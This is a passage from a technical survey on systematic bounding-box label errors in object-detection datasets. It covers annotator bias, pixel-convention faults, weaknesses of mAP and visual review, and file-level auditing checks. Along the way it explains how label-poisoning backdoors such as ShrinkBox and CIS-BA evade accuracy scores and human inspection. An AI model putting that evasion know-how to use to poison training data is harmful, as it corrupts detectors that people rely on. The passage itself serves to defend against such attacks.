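Annotators who follow the same rules still draw different boxes. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), seven experts boxed the same two objects in one scene. Their boxes differed noticeably, and individual experts were also inconsistent between frames. If each annotator's habits are stable, dividing the work by camera or time of day produces conditional shifts in the labels.

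There is also evidence that annotators share habits. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) found that annotators' clicks on objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, leaned consistently towards the top-right corner. It found no visible bias in COCO, where annotators placed icons on the objects instead, so the tool may matter as much as the person. The study looked at clicks rather than boxes, but some annotation projects start from a click on each object, and a careless conversion could carry the bias over into the boxes.

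Annotator fatigue is a popular explanation for inaccurate boxes, but there is much less evidence for it. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, attribute box errors to tired annotators and argue that each dataset therefore has an average size error, which may differ between small and large objects. They didn't measure fatigue or compare the work of individual annotators. During training, they enlarge and shrink each label by a few pixels, compare the prediction with the original, enlarged and shrunken boxes, and count only the best match. They report higher accuracy, but this doesn't confirm their explanation, because the method allows for boxes that are too large as well as too small and could help just as much if the errors were random. Testing for fatigue would require the order in which each annotator drew the boxes.

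### Pixel coordinates

Software can shift every box in a dataset even if annotators drew them all correctly. In the PyTorch forum thread *Exact coordinates of bounding box for Mask R-CNN?*, ZimoNitrome asked for the correct box around a two-by-two block of pixels. If coordinates mark the corners of pixels, the box runs from 2 to 4 in each direction. If the right and bottom edges are the indices of the last pixels inside the box, it runs from 2 to 3. If whole numbers mark the centres of pixels, it runs from 1.5 to 3.5. A reply recommended the first convention, which matches popular detectors, but all three are in use.

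Converting incorrectly between conventions leaves a characteristic error. The table shows the signed error on each edge, in pixels, and the resulting IoU for square boxes of two sizes. The first row shows another common fault, in which one program numbers the first pixel 1 and the next assumes it is 0.

| Fault | Left and top | Right and bottom | IoU at 100 pixels | IoU at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
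| Counted from 1, read as if from 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Number of the last pixel read as the edge | 0 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Centre-based coordinates read as corner-based | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

These errors are the same number of pixels on every box, so they are tiny relative to large objects. Their fixed size makes them easy to distinguish from errors that scale with the box, such as those from an annotator who draws boxes 5% too tight or an attack like ShrinkBox.

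Some coordinate faults affect only part of the training data. *Compatibility with Other Libraries*, a page in the documentation for the widely used detection library Detectron2, explains that the library reads COCO's box coordinates as positions from 0 to the image width. It reads the coordinates of keypoints, such as a person's elbow, as pixel numbers from 0 to the width minus 1. The difference affects mirroring, which training programs often use to add variety. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box from x = 100 to x = 200 should run from 440 to 540 after mirroring. If a programmer uses the keypoint formula, it runs from 439 to 539, so only the mirrored copies have boxes shifted one pixel to the left. An auditor who checks only the annotation file won't find this error, because it arises during training.

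Detectors can have offsets of their own. Many use a step called RoIAlign to extract the features for each candidate box from a coarse grid of values computed from the image. According to a comment in Detectron2's source code, the original version of this step was misaligned by half a grid cell. If a cell is 16 image pixels wide, that is 8 pixels. The same comment says the misalignment doesn't reduce accuracy if the detector has convolutional layers after this step, presumably because they learn to compensate. The *RoiAlign* operator in ONNX, a standard for moving models between programs, still offers the step with and without the half-cell correction. A model trained in one mode and run in the other could draw displaced boxes, and an auditor who compared them with the labels might wrongly conclude that the labels were displaced.

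### Labels that a model proposes

To save time, many projects have a model draw the boxes and then ask people to approve or correct them. This can introduce a shift even if the model's errors are random, because people correct some kinds of errors more often than others.

In *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024), Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues took boxes that three detectors predicted on COCO and changed their area to half, two-thirds, one and a half times or twice the original. They asked 123 people which version best identified the object. Participants chose enlarged boxes more often than original or shrunken ones, for objects of all sizes and even when the original fitted almost perfectly. Increasing the area of every box by half cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors, from 36.7 to 5.5, and doubling the area cut it to zero. The detectors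 produced boxes that were too large about as often as too small.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 boxes, half of them 10% too tall and half 10% too short. If reviewers correct 20% of the tall boxes but 60% of the short ones, 400 tall and 200 short boxes go into the dataset unchanged. Those 600 are on average 3.3% too tall, although the model had no bias. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a real annotation project. It may be weaker there because annotators are usually told to make boxes tight, whereas Strafforello and colleagues asked people which box best identified an object. But reviewers tend to accept whatever a tool proposes, and Strafforello and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked boxes approved some with an IoU below 0.50.

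In fully automatic labels, the shift depends on the object. *AmodalBox* (2026) describes automatic 3D labelling that groups nearby laser points and fits a box to each group, so the box covers only the part of the object the laser reached. The error is largest for buses, trailers and construction vehicles, because the sensor often detects only a fraction of them. As a result, boxes are too small for a few classes and roughly right for the others. An attacker who targeted large vehicles might produce the same pattern.

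### How often boxes are badly placed

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, paid for 5,000 hours of work to re-annotate four popular datasets. Annotators first marked every object with a point. One person then drew a box around each marked object, another checked the box, and at least 11 people voted on the object's class. The researchers compared the new boxes with the originals and called an original misaligned if its highest IoU with an otherwise unmatched new box was above 0.1 but no more than 0.5. At 0.1 or below, they counted the object as missing from the original labels.

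The rates are reported under two criteria. The loose criterion includes objects of any size if at least half of the votes agreed on the class. The strict one requires 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. Both sets of rates are percentages of all original boxes.

| Dataset | Original boxes | Misaligned, loose | Misaligned, strict | Missing, loose | Wrong class, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
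| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 21.0% | 9.5% | 44.1% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 18.1% | 5.5% | 57.4% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 7.0% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 3.8% | 2.1% | 8.4% | 0.1% |

The low figure for Cityscapes is misleading. In its training set, annotators saw the original boxes and added new ones only for objects that had none, so the comparison couldn't reveal badly drawn originals. In the validation set, where they drew everything again, 1,255 of the original boxes (12.3%) were misaligned by the loose criterion.

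Some of these boxes may reflect different conventions rather than mistakes, because COCO and KITTI had no explicit annotation rules to follow and Penquitt and colleagues wrote their own. In a crowd, an unlabelled person who overlaps a labelled neighbour can also count as a misaligned box instead of a missing one. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold separates the two perfectly.

The definition also leaves out every shift that is small compared with the box. A square box has to shrink by about 15% of its width on each side before its IoU with the correct box falls to 0.50. If every box in a dataset were too tight by 5% of its width or height on each side, the IoU would be 0.81 and none of them would count as misaligned. The rates also don't measure whether the boxes err in one direction. KITTI's rate would be 18.1% whether its 7,167 misaligned boxes were all too small or missed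 at random in every direction.

For comparison, ShrinkBox altered only 592 boxes to get its main result on KITTI. Under its shrinking rule, only the altered boxes on cars closer than about 12 metres would count as misaligned here, and they would be a small minority among thousands of unintentional errors.

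## Why accuracy scores, clean test sets and visual checks miss these errors

Before using a new dataset, a team will usually train a detector on part of it, compute mAP on the rest and look through a sample of the boxes. Consistently wrong labels can pass both checks, and simple arithmetic explains much of why some pass and others don't.

### What a misplaced edge costs

Suppose a box has the right size but sits $s$ pixels too far to one side. If it is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high, it shares an area of $(w-s)h$ with the correct box, and together the two cover $(w+s)h$. The height cancels out:

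$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-s}{w+s}$$

The same 3-pixel error therefore costs a small object far more than a large one.

| Width of the object | IoU after a 3-pixel sideways error | Thresholds passed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.94 | 9 |
| 50 pixels | 0.89 | 8 |
| 32 pixels | 0.83 | 7 |
| 16 pixels | 0.68 | 4 |

The formula also implies that a box passes at threshold $t$ if it is shifted sideways by at most $(1-t)/(1+t)$ of its width. This limit is 1/3 of the width at 0.50, 1/7 at 0.75 and 1/39 at 0.95. A detector could place the box for every 90-pixel-wide car 30 pixels too far left, and every box would still pass at the 0.50 threshold.

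If a box shrinks around its centre, its IoU with the original is the share of the area remaining. Shahzad and colleagues' example of an inconspicuous ShrinkBox label has lost 34% of its area, so its IoU is 0.66 and it passes at four thresholds. Moving the original box sideways by a fifth of its width would lower the IoU by about as much. Under the attack's shrinking rule, the box for a car 10 metres away fails at every threshold, but a car's box passes at three thresholds at 20 metres, six at 40 metres and eight at 60 metres. A score computed against clean labels would therefore reveal the tampering mainly on the nearest cars.

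### When a single pixel matters

These figures suggest that small errors on large objects hardly affect mAP. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) seems to contradict this, concluding that AP is overly sensitive to small errors. Borji moved every predicted box in the COCO validation set by one pixel, in one of eight directions chosen at random, and recomputed the scores. Borji ran this test once with the labels themselves as predictions, which scored perfectly before the move, and once with predictions from Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector.

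| Boxes moved by one pixel | mAP | AP at 0.50 | AP at 0.75 | mAP, small objects | mAP, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used as predictions | −23.8% | −3.8% | −18.7% | −41.7% | −1.7% |
| Mask R-CNN predictions | −8.4% | −1.5% | −9.6% | −23.1% | −1.4% |

In both findings, scores fell mainly for small objects and barely changed for large ones. COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels. A 16-pixel square moved one pixel diagonally has an IoU of 0.78 with its original position, which fails four of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. Scores fell less for real predictions than for perfect ones, presumably because real predictions were already a few pixels off and a random move sometimes reduced the error.

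More important for an audit is what Borji held fixed. The predictions moved and the labels stayed where they were, and Borji knew the score before the move. When the labels themselves are shifted, neither condition need hold. Suppose the training and test labels share a shift $s$ and the detector learns it. In the terms of the edge model, a test label is at $o=t+s+\varepsilon$ and the prediction is at $p=t+s+e$, where $e$ is the detector's own error. Then

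$$p-o=e-\varepsilon,\qquad p-t=s+e$$

The benchmark score depends on the first difference, where the shift cancels out. Only the second difference contains the shift, and computing it requires the true edge $t$. If every label is 10 pixels too far left and the predictions match the labels exactly, the predicted box for a 100-pixel-wide car has an IoU of 1 with the test label but 0.82 with the correct box.

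Even with correct test labels, the auditor needs something to compare the score with. In Shahzad and colleagues' clean baselines, AP for cars was 74.9 with the smallest YOLOv9 model they used and 79.9 with the largest. A car AP of 75 could therefore come from a larger detector trained on damaged labels or a smaller one trained on good labels. The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. When Borji moved all boxes the same way, left and right shifts lowered the score by about the same amount.

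Averaging over objects and classes can also hide a conditional shift. Suppose a class has 1,000 objects in the test set, 20 of which contain a trigger, and the detector would otherwise find all 1,000 without a false alarm. If it misplaces the boxes for those 20 so badly that they fail at every IoU threshold, precision drops to roughly 0.98 and recall stops at 0.98, so AP for the class falls from 1 to about 0.96. In a dataset with 80 classes, such as COCO, that lowers mAP by 0.05 percentage points. Retraining with a different random seed could easily change mAP by more.

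Scores for separate groups of boxes avoid this dilution. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) adds scores for separate zones of the image, because detectors usually perform worse near the border and ordinary AP doesn't reveal this. An auditor could do the same by camera, time of day or annotator, but they have to think of the right grouping first, and the test labels within each group have to be correct.

### Why detectors learn a shift

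The cancellation depends on the detector learning the shift instead of averaging it away. Training adjusts the detector to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the distance between prediction and label. If the loss is the squared distance, the best single prediction for a set of similar-looking objects is the mean of their labels, which keeps the shift and removes most of the random error. Many detectors instead use the absolute distance or a loss based on IoU. The best prediction is then closer to the median than the mean, but it still includes any shift that every label shares.

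The effect of a conditional shift depends on whether the condition is visible in the image. Suppose one of four annotators draws boxes 8 pixels too narrow, and all four get the same mix of images. Nothing in an image shows who drew its boxes, so a detector trained with squared error makes boxes about 2 pixels too narrow everywhere. If that annotator instead labels all the night images and the others label the day images, the detector can learn the full 8-pixel error at night and none by day. A backdoor works the same way, with a trigger in place of darkness.

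Older experiments on box errors mostly tested random ones. Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, trained a detector on thermal video of drones after moving the training boxes by random amounts that averaged zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, the share of drones found fell from 97.5% to 90.8%. At 10% of object size, or about 5 pixels, it fell to 29.9%. Much of that drop came from lower confidence scores rather than misplaced boxes, because the share recovered to 87.8% when they lowered the confidence cut-off until false alarms returned to their original rate. They also reprint results from a 2019 study of KITTI by Chadwick and Newman, in which AP fell from 0.629 to 0.577 and then 0.502 as the probability of shifting a box rose to 0.25 and then 0.5.

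In many video projects, annotators draw boxes by hand in some frames and tracking software fills in the rest. Koksal and colleagues note that a tracker can drift in one direction, which is the case that matters most here, but they simulated only errors without a preferred direction.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence of averaging in *Narrowing the Gap*. They added independent random errors to all four edges of every COCO training box and tested two detectors, FCOS and Faster R-CNN, on the original validation labels.

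| Standard deviation of the error on each edge | FCOS, mAP | FCOS, AP at 0.50 | Faster R-CNN, mAP | Faster R-CNN, AP at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.5 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% of box width or height | 37.1 | 56.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 |
| 10% of box width or height | 33.5 | 54.9 | 33.3 | 56.3 |

At the lower noise level, every training box was visibly rough, yet the detectors lost less than two points. During training, Wang and colleagues also compared the predictions with the original boxes, which were not used to adjust the detector. The predictions fitted the original boxes better than the noisy ones used for training. This is expected if random errors average out, although the losses at 10% show that the averaging is incomplete.

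To see what errors real carelessness produces, one study had annotators relabel 12,000 COCO images under loose instructions, which required only that someone else could tell which object each box meant. Compared with COCO's labels, the edge errors mostly centred on zero and grew in proportion to object size. Training on these boxes lowered mAP by about 1.5 points. So haste alone doesn't have to produce a systematic shift, at least in that group of annotators.

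Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and consistent errors in training labels for networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans pixel by pixel. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, an overlap measure similar to IoU. To create random errors, they warped each training outline by moving the points of a grid laid over it. This lowered the Dice score by only 4% to 6%, even with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, which they call unrealistically large. Shifting every training outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a constant 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the four networks.

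Cutting away about half of each tumour's outline lowered scores by 5% to 8% when the left side was always removed. Scores didn't fall at all when the removed part was a rectangle of random size and position, with the same average loss of area.

The contrast between random and consistent errors is probably weaker in real datasets. Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new random error each time the network saw an image, so it could average over many versions of the same outline. In a real dataset, each box keeps the same error throughout training, so the network can average only across different objects. Their study also used outlines rather than boxes. But ShrinkBox shows that detectors can learn consistent box errors, since a few hundred consistently shrunken boxes were enough to teach a detector to shrink others.

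### Test sets without the trigger, or with the same bias

A clean test set, with unaltered images and correct labels, exposes an overall shift well because the shift appears in the detector's predictions but not in the test labels. For a backdoor, it measures only how the detector behaves without the trigger. ShrinkBox's trigger is a Pokéball on a car, which appears in no standard KITTI image, so testing on those images can't detect the backdoor, however accurate the labels are.

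If the trigger is an ordinary scene, the test set will probably contain some examples of it. The people under umbrellas who would set off Zhao and colleagues' backdoor should make up only about 0.4% of the boxes in COCO's validation images, which helps explain why the attack hardly changed the overall score.

Shahzad and colleagues go further and say that an infected detector will also keep its mAP on images that contain the trigger. This is true only because they scored those images against shrunken labels, so a prediction counted as correct if it made the error the attacker wanted. Their result does not show what mAP a buyer would measure on triggered images with correct labels.

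Their own figures also limit the claim. With 1% of the eligible training boxes altered, AP for cars was 15.3 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones for the smallest YOLOv9 model, 8.2 for the next size and 6.8 for the largest. They acknowledge that the difference in mAP is still not negligible at 4%, the ratio used in the paper's main result. They attribute the gap to models that hadn't fully learned the association. Those models would have drawn some boxes near the correct size, which didn't match the shrunken labels. At a ratio of 75%, the models scored higher on triggered images than on clean ones. A high score on this test therefore means the detector has learned the false labels well.

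The paper doesn't give AP against correct labels for the triggered cars. A 2024 experiment by Strafforello and colleagues suggests how large the drop could be. They shrank every box that Faster R-CNN predicted on COCO to 67% of its area, close to the shrinkage in the ShrinkBox example, and scored the results against the unaltered labels. The mAP fell from 36.7 to 5.1, and AP at the 0.50 threshold fell from 54.1 to 37.1. Perfect predictions shrunk by this much would still count as correct at four of the ten IoU thresholds and keep 40% of their mAP, but Faster R-CNN's predictions kept only 14% because the detector's own errors added to the shrinkage. Testing against correct labels would therefore reveal an effect of this size immediately, provided the test images contained the trigger.

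Test labels often come from the same annotators, instructions and software as the training labels. Penquitt and colleagues show how much this can inflate a detector's score. They scored six detectors on KITTI twice, once against the original labels and once against their own new ones. Three had been fine-tuned on the original labels. The other three were open-vocabulary detectors, which detect whatever objects a text prompt names, and had apparently not been fine-tuned on those labels.

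| Detector | Type | mAP, original labels | mAP, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Fine-tuned | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Fine-tuned | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fine-tuned | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | Open-vocabulary | 9.3 | 9.6 |

RT-DETR-L scores far higher than Grounding DINO on KITTI's original labels but 12 points lower on the new ones. Most of this change is due to missing boxes. KITTI's original labels leave out many small and partly hidden objects, and Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models are biased towards the data they learned from. If a detector had learned to ignore an object, its score didn't suffer as long as the test labels also left that object out. The table doesn't measure shifted edges, but a shift in both the training and test labels would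 be hidden in the same way. KITTI is an extreme case. On COCO, RT-DETR-L fell only from 52.4 to 47.2, and on Cityscapes, where the annotations differed less, all six detectors scored higher on the new labels.

The omissions may depend on who is in the picture. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes images in the Open Images dataset where some people have boxes and others beside them don't. It warns that a detector could learn to miss certain groups in certain settings, and that this would be hard to notice because the validation and test labels also have gaps.

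Errors left in the test labels can hide the benefit of correcting the training labels. Koksal and colleagues corrected the boxes in 66 of their 100 drone videos and retrained the detector. Its tracking accuracy, which is based on average IoU, rose from 73.6% to 74.8% on the old validation labels. When they corrected the validation labels too, the same detector scored 76.3%, so the old labels had hidden more than half of the improvement. If the boxes are shifted across the whole dataset, correcting only the training labels could even lower the score, since the predictions would no longer share the shift in the test labels.

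### How well people judge a box

Reviewers can spot gross errors by eye, such as a person labelled "stop sign" or a box on empty road. Judging whether a box is the right size is much harder.

Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Best of both worlds*, found it "surprisingly difficult" to train people to tell a box with an IoU of 0.3 from one with an IoU of 0.5. They considered telling workers that the object should fill more than half of the box, but this rule fails for objects such as a diagonal corkscrew, which fills only a small part of even a perfect box. They set the standard for a correct box at an IoU of 0.7. Paid online workers applying this standard accepted 77% of the correct boxes and rejected 93% of the wrong ones, taking about six seconds per box.

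Workers rejected 93% of the wrong boxes, but only boxes that failed the 0.7 IoU standard counted as wrong. Under the ShrinkBox rule, altered boxes on cars beyond about 26 metres have an IoU above 0.7 with the original box, so a worker who accepted one would have been correct by that standard.

Russakovsky and colleagues say that two annotators who draw the same object differ by about 5 pixels on each side, which they put at an IoU of roughly 0.90 for an object 200 pixels square. If an annotator draws every edge 5 pixels too far in, each box is within the normal disagreement between two careful people, and a reviewer who checks boxes one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. The pattern appears only when someone measures many boxes and records the direction of each error as well as its size.

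*Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar et al., 2022) tested whether people treat boxes that are too small differently from boxes that are too large. On COCO images, more than 70 participants, recruited from research groups and the researchers' peers, judged boxes that differed from the label only in size. At an IoU of 0.9, most had no preference between the small box and the large one. At 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they preferred the large one.

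In a second task, participants accepted or rejected a single box. They accepted undersized boxes more often than not at an IoU of 0.7, when 30% of the area was missing, and for large objects even at 0.5. They accepted oversized boxes at every level, including 0.3, where the box has more than three times the area of the object. Participants were judging whether a box was good enough as a detection, so an auditor told to look for loose or tight edges should do better. But a casual reviewer is probably less likely to catch boxes that are too large than boxes that are too small.

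Object size also affects which checks catch a misplaced box. In *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023), participants saw the correct box in green and rated a randomly placed red one from very poor to very good. They were more lenient than IoU towards small objects, giving the same rating at lower overlap than for large ones. An error of a few pixels also lowers IoU most on small objects, so an accuracy score against correct labels is a better check for them than visual inspection. On large objects, a shift of a few per cent of the width can get past both checks.

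Reviewers also have trouble catching wrong class names and missing boxes. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class raised that class's share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and 7 points for Pascal VOC, but had no such effect on KITTI. A false name is therefore more likely to get past review if the true and false classes look alike.

To find missing objects, Penquitt and colleagues went through each image three times, showing annotators the earlier marks and asking them to add what was missing. Experts who later checked a sample found that the new labels still lacked 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. An auditor who skims an image once will miss more than that, so finding no obvious omissions in a sample is weak evidence that nobody deleted any boxes.

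### Measuring the direction of the error

Borji suggests human judgement and performance in a downstream task, one that uses the detector's boxes as input, as alternatives to AP. Given how people judge boxes, the downstream task is the more promising of the two. A simpler score also helps, the signed size error. For each prediction that matches a reference box, drawn independently of the labels under audit, it is

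$$e_h=\frac{h_{\text{pred}}-h_{\text{ref}}}{h_{\text{ref}}}$$

and likewise for the width. A box that has lost 34% of its area in proportion is 19% too short, so $e_h$ is −0.19. If every box is like this, the average is −0.19. If half are 19% too short and half 19% too tall, it is zero. The same principle applies to position. Justo Miro and colleagues could tell that boxes ran ahead of moving vehicles in one dataset and lagged behind in two others only because they kept the sign.

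This score and AP can diverge considerably. Strafforello and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three detectors with a loss that penalises boxes more for being too small than for being too large. At a moderate setting, 80% to 90% of the predictions were larger than the labels, and predictions averaged about 1.2 times the size of the labels. They report that AP did not fall too much. Someone who looked only at AP might have attributed the drop to ordinary variation between training runs, but counting oversized and undersized boxes would have revealed the change.

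The rule for matching predictions to reference boxes can create a bias. Although ordinary detectors show no overall preference for large or small boxes, Strafforello and colleagues found more large ones among poor matches, with an IoU of 0.3 to 0.5. They explain that a large box placed at random is more likely than a small one to overlap an object. An auditor who accepts such loose matches will find an average size error above zero even for an unbiased detector. A strict threshold, however, throws out the badly shrunken boxes that the auditor is looking for.

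A signed average also misses any shift that the reference boxes share. Koksal and colleagues' corrections to the drone labels averaged 0.10 pixels horizontally and 0.01 vertically, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 pixels. These near-zero averages don't rule out a constant shift, because the correction method located each box by matching it to the previous frame and then removed any steady trend. If every box in a video had been 5 pixels too far left, the corrected boxes would have been too.

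A downstream task can supply a reference that is independent of the boxes, such as the measured distance to each car in the ShrinkBox study. With 10% or 20% of eligible boxes altered, AP for cars on triggered images was within 1.5 points of the clean score, but the distance error was about 5 metres, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 metres for detectors trained on clean labels. At the lowest poisoning ratio, 1%, the attack was least reliable, but the distance error still rose from 1.69 to 3.63 metres for the smallest YOLOv9 model and from 1.71 to 2.56 metres for the smallest YOLOv10 model. The error stayed near normal on images without the trigger, so this test, like the others, requires triggered images.

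Shahzad and colleagues report the mean absolute error, which does not show whether estimates are too near or too far. A signed mean would be more sensitive to this kind of fault, because ordinary errors in the two directions would largely cancel but the false 5 metres would not.

Each downstream task is affected by only some box errors. If distance is calculated as inversely proportional to box height, a box that is 10% too short puts a car at 40 metres about 4.4 metres too far away. Moving a correct box sideways by 5% of its width lowers IoU by about the same amount but doesn't change the distance. A consistent height error can also stop affecting distance if someone fits the distance formula to boxes with that error. If every box is 10% too short, the fitted constant is also 10% too small, so the distances are correct. The error would then show up only when someone replaced the detector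 with one trained on better labels, and every car appeared 10% closer than it was.

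## Checks that use only the annotation file and recorded measurements

An auditor can search the annotation file for entries that break the format's rules, contradict each other or are physically impossible, without drawing new boxes or training a detector. These checks take little enough computation to run on every box. Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, tried nine of them on OSDaR23, a railway dataset that people had already inspected by hand. Four of the checks, such as a size limit for each kind of object, would work in any field. The other five are specific to railways, including one that flags any track that continues above the horizon.

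The program found 35,931 errors that the inspectors had missed, or 2.18% of about 1.65 million boxes, lines, outlines and attached details. Human reviewers confirmed all of the findings from six of the rules and 96% to 97% of those from the other three. Freund and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the rules missed, and none of the rules tests whether a box's edges follow the outline of its object.

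### Impossible coordinates

The simplest rules apply to single boxes. The right edge must lie to the right of the left edge, the bottom edge must lie below the top edge, the box must lie inside the image, and the class name must be on the dataset's list. Checking these rules finds every zero-size box in Luo and colleagues' attack, as well as many conversion mistakes. For example, if a script swaps x and y in an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a box that starts at x = 500 lands below the image.

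A box that extends past the image border can be correct if the annotation rules ask for the whole object, as with a car half outside the picture. Quality control for *xView* (2018), a dataset of overhead images, included searching for boxes outside the image and for images with no boxes. An image with no boxes may contain no objects, or someone may have deleted its labels.

The border is useful in another way, because its true position is known. If an object continues past the border and the rules ask only for its visible part, one edge of its box should lie exactly on the border. A fault in the pixel convention moves all of these edges to the same wrong value. In an image 640 pixels wide, they would be here:

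| Fault | Left edge of boxes at the left border | Right edge of boxes at the right border |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 640 |
| Counted from 1, read as if from 0 | 1 | 641 |
| Number of the last pixel read as the edge | 0 | 639 |
| Centre-based coordinates read as corner-based | −0.5 | 639.5 |

An auditor can count the boxes at each coordinate value and look for a spike. The first two faults together would put the spikes at 1 and 640. Some programs trim boxes to fit the image, which turns 641 into 640, so both sides are worth checking. Annotators who stop a little short of the border produce a spread of values instead of a spike. This test finds a one-pixel fault without any reference boxes, but it can't detect a habit or an attack that affects only objects in the middle of the image.

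### Two boxes on one object

An auditor can find duplicates by computing the IoU of every pair of boxes in each image and inspecting the pairs with the highest overlap first. Penquitt and colleagues cleaned their new labels this way, stopping when the share of real duplicates among recently inspected pairs was low enough.

Their duplicates arose innocently, either because a second annotator drew a new box where one already existed or because annotators marked the same vehicle once as a car and once as a van. They also show a separate car and van whose boxes overlap heavily, so deleting one box from every such pair would remove correct labels. Checking for high overlap also misses some duplicates. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes three probable duplicates that survived such a check in a sample of 200 images, mainly because the boxes were so imprecise that they looked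 like different objects.

The search would catch the extra boxes that *Phantom* adds, provided it compares boxes of different classes as well as boxes of the same class. In the variant that moves boxes, the extra box is always to the right of the original. One box in any pair is to the right of the other, so an auditor can use this pattern only if the edit history or the order of the label numbers shows which box was added later. If the direction were random, the later box would be on the right in ten out of ten pairs about one time in a thousand.

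### Comparing annotators, batches and versions

An auditor who has no reference boxes to measure errors against can still compare groups of boxes that should be alike. If a project assigns images to annotators at random, each annotator's objects have about the same average size, so a large difference in average box size comes from how the annotators draw boxes.

Finding that difference takes a lot of boxes, because objects vary in size much more than drawing habits do. It helps to compare the logarithm of box height, so that a 5% error counts equally on large and small objects. If these logarithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two annotators' averages, with $n$ boxes each, has a standard error of

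$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.7, meaning about two-thirds of the boxes are between half and twice the typical height. For a 5% difference to reach two standard errors, each annotator must have drawn about 1,570 boxes. If the dataset includes the distance to each object, the auditor can multiply height by distance first, which removes most of the variation. If that lowers $\sigma$ to 0.1, 32 boxes per annotator are enough. In a project with 20 annotators, about one will differ from the rest by two standard errors by chance, so a suspicious result needs a second test on other boxes.

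This comparison can find an annotator who draws tight boxes, or a batch from a faulty tool. Counting box sizes would also reveal the identical boxes that Chan and colleagues added. ShrinkBox is harder to find this way unless the altered boxes are concentrated in one batch.

The most common innocent cause of a difference between groups is probably that they contained different images. An annotator who received all the motorway footage will draw smaller boxes around cars than one who received car parks. Labels can also shift because the instructions changed. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which classifies 18 kinds of error in data for self-driving, attributes inaccurate labels largely to unclear instructions and technical inconsistencies. If average box size jumps on a particular date, the auditor should check whether the project issued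 new instructions that day. Comparing boxes within the same camera, class and time of day removes some of these differences, and using images that two people labelled independently removes nearly all of them.

No published study seems to have measured how well such comparisons work without reference boxes. *xView* instead compared each batch with a set of expert labels. A batch passed if it had at least 75% precision and 95% recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A batch could therefore have passed even if every box had lost 30% of its area.

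Comparing two versions of the same file is much more powerful, because object size no longer matters. The auditor matches boxes by their label numbers and lists every box added, deleted, renamed or moved, with the signed change in each edge. In a ShrinkBox file, 592 car boxes would have become smaller and none larger. Each box's width and height would have shrunk by the same percentage, which rarely happens when people correct boxes by hand. The list would also show FLIP's false labels concentrated between two classes. A bulk correction by the dataset's owner can look similar, but the owner should be able to explain it. For a public dataset, the original publisher's copy can serve as the earlier version.

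### Classes that appear or disappear together

A label-only backdoor such as CIS-BA can leave every box with a plausible size and position, but it changes how often classes appear together in particular arrangements. For each pair of classes, an auditor can count how often one appears above, below, beside or overlapping the other, then compare the counts with those from the validation set, an earlier version of the dataset or another annotator's work. If an attacker deletes the label of a person under an umbrella, the count of people below umbrellas falls. If the attacker relabels the person as a stop sign instead, the count of stop signs below umbrellas also rises. Deleting the umbrella's box along with the person's still lowers the first count, even though no single image's labels then look odd.

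A count of zero is suspicious only if the expected count is large enough. If an arrangement should occur $\lambda$ times and the occurrences are independent, the chance of never seeing it is about $e^{-\lambda}$. That chance is 5% if three were expected and about 1 in 22,000 if ten were. Zhao and colleagues altered 3,645 person–umbrella pairs, so chance could not explain their absence. They also report that their backdoor stops working if the arrangement is too rare in the training data. An auditor can therefore start with the pairs of classes that overlap most often.

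Less obvious cases are harder to distinguish from chance because there are so many comparisons. With 80 classes there are 6,400 ordered pairs, including each class with itself, and five relative positions for each pair make 32,000 counts. Even at a significance threshold of 0.001, about 32 counts would be flagged by chance in clean data.

Annotation rules also produce gaps that look like this attack. Waymo's annotators draw one "cyclist" box around a rider and bicycle together, so its labels should contain almost no pedestrians directly above bicycles. COCO allows one box for a whole crowd, as Penquitt and colleagues point out, so people under umbrellas at a busy market may not have their own boxes. Counting combinations can't reveal an attack whose condition isn't in the file, such as cloudy weather. If the camera or the project recorded weather, time of day or place, the auditor can add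 those measurements to the table as columns.

### Box height against measured distance

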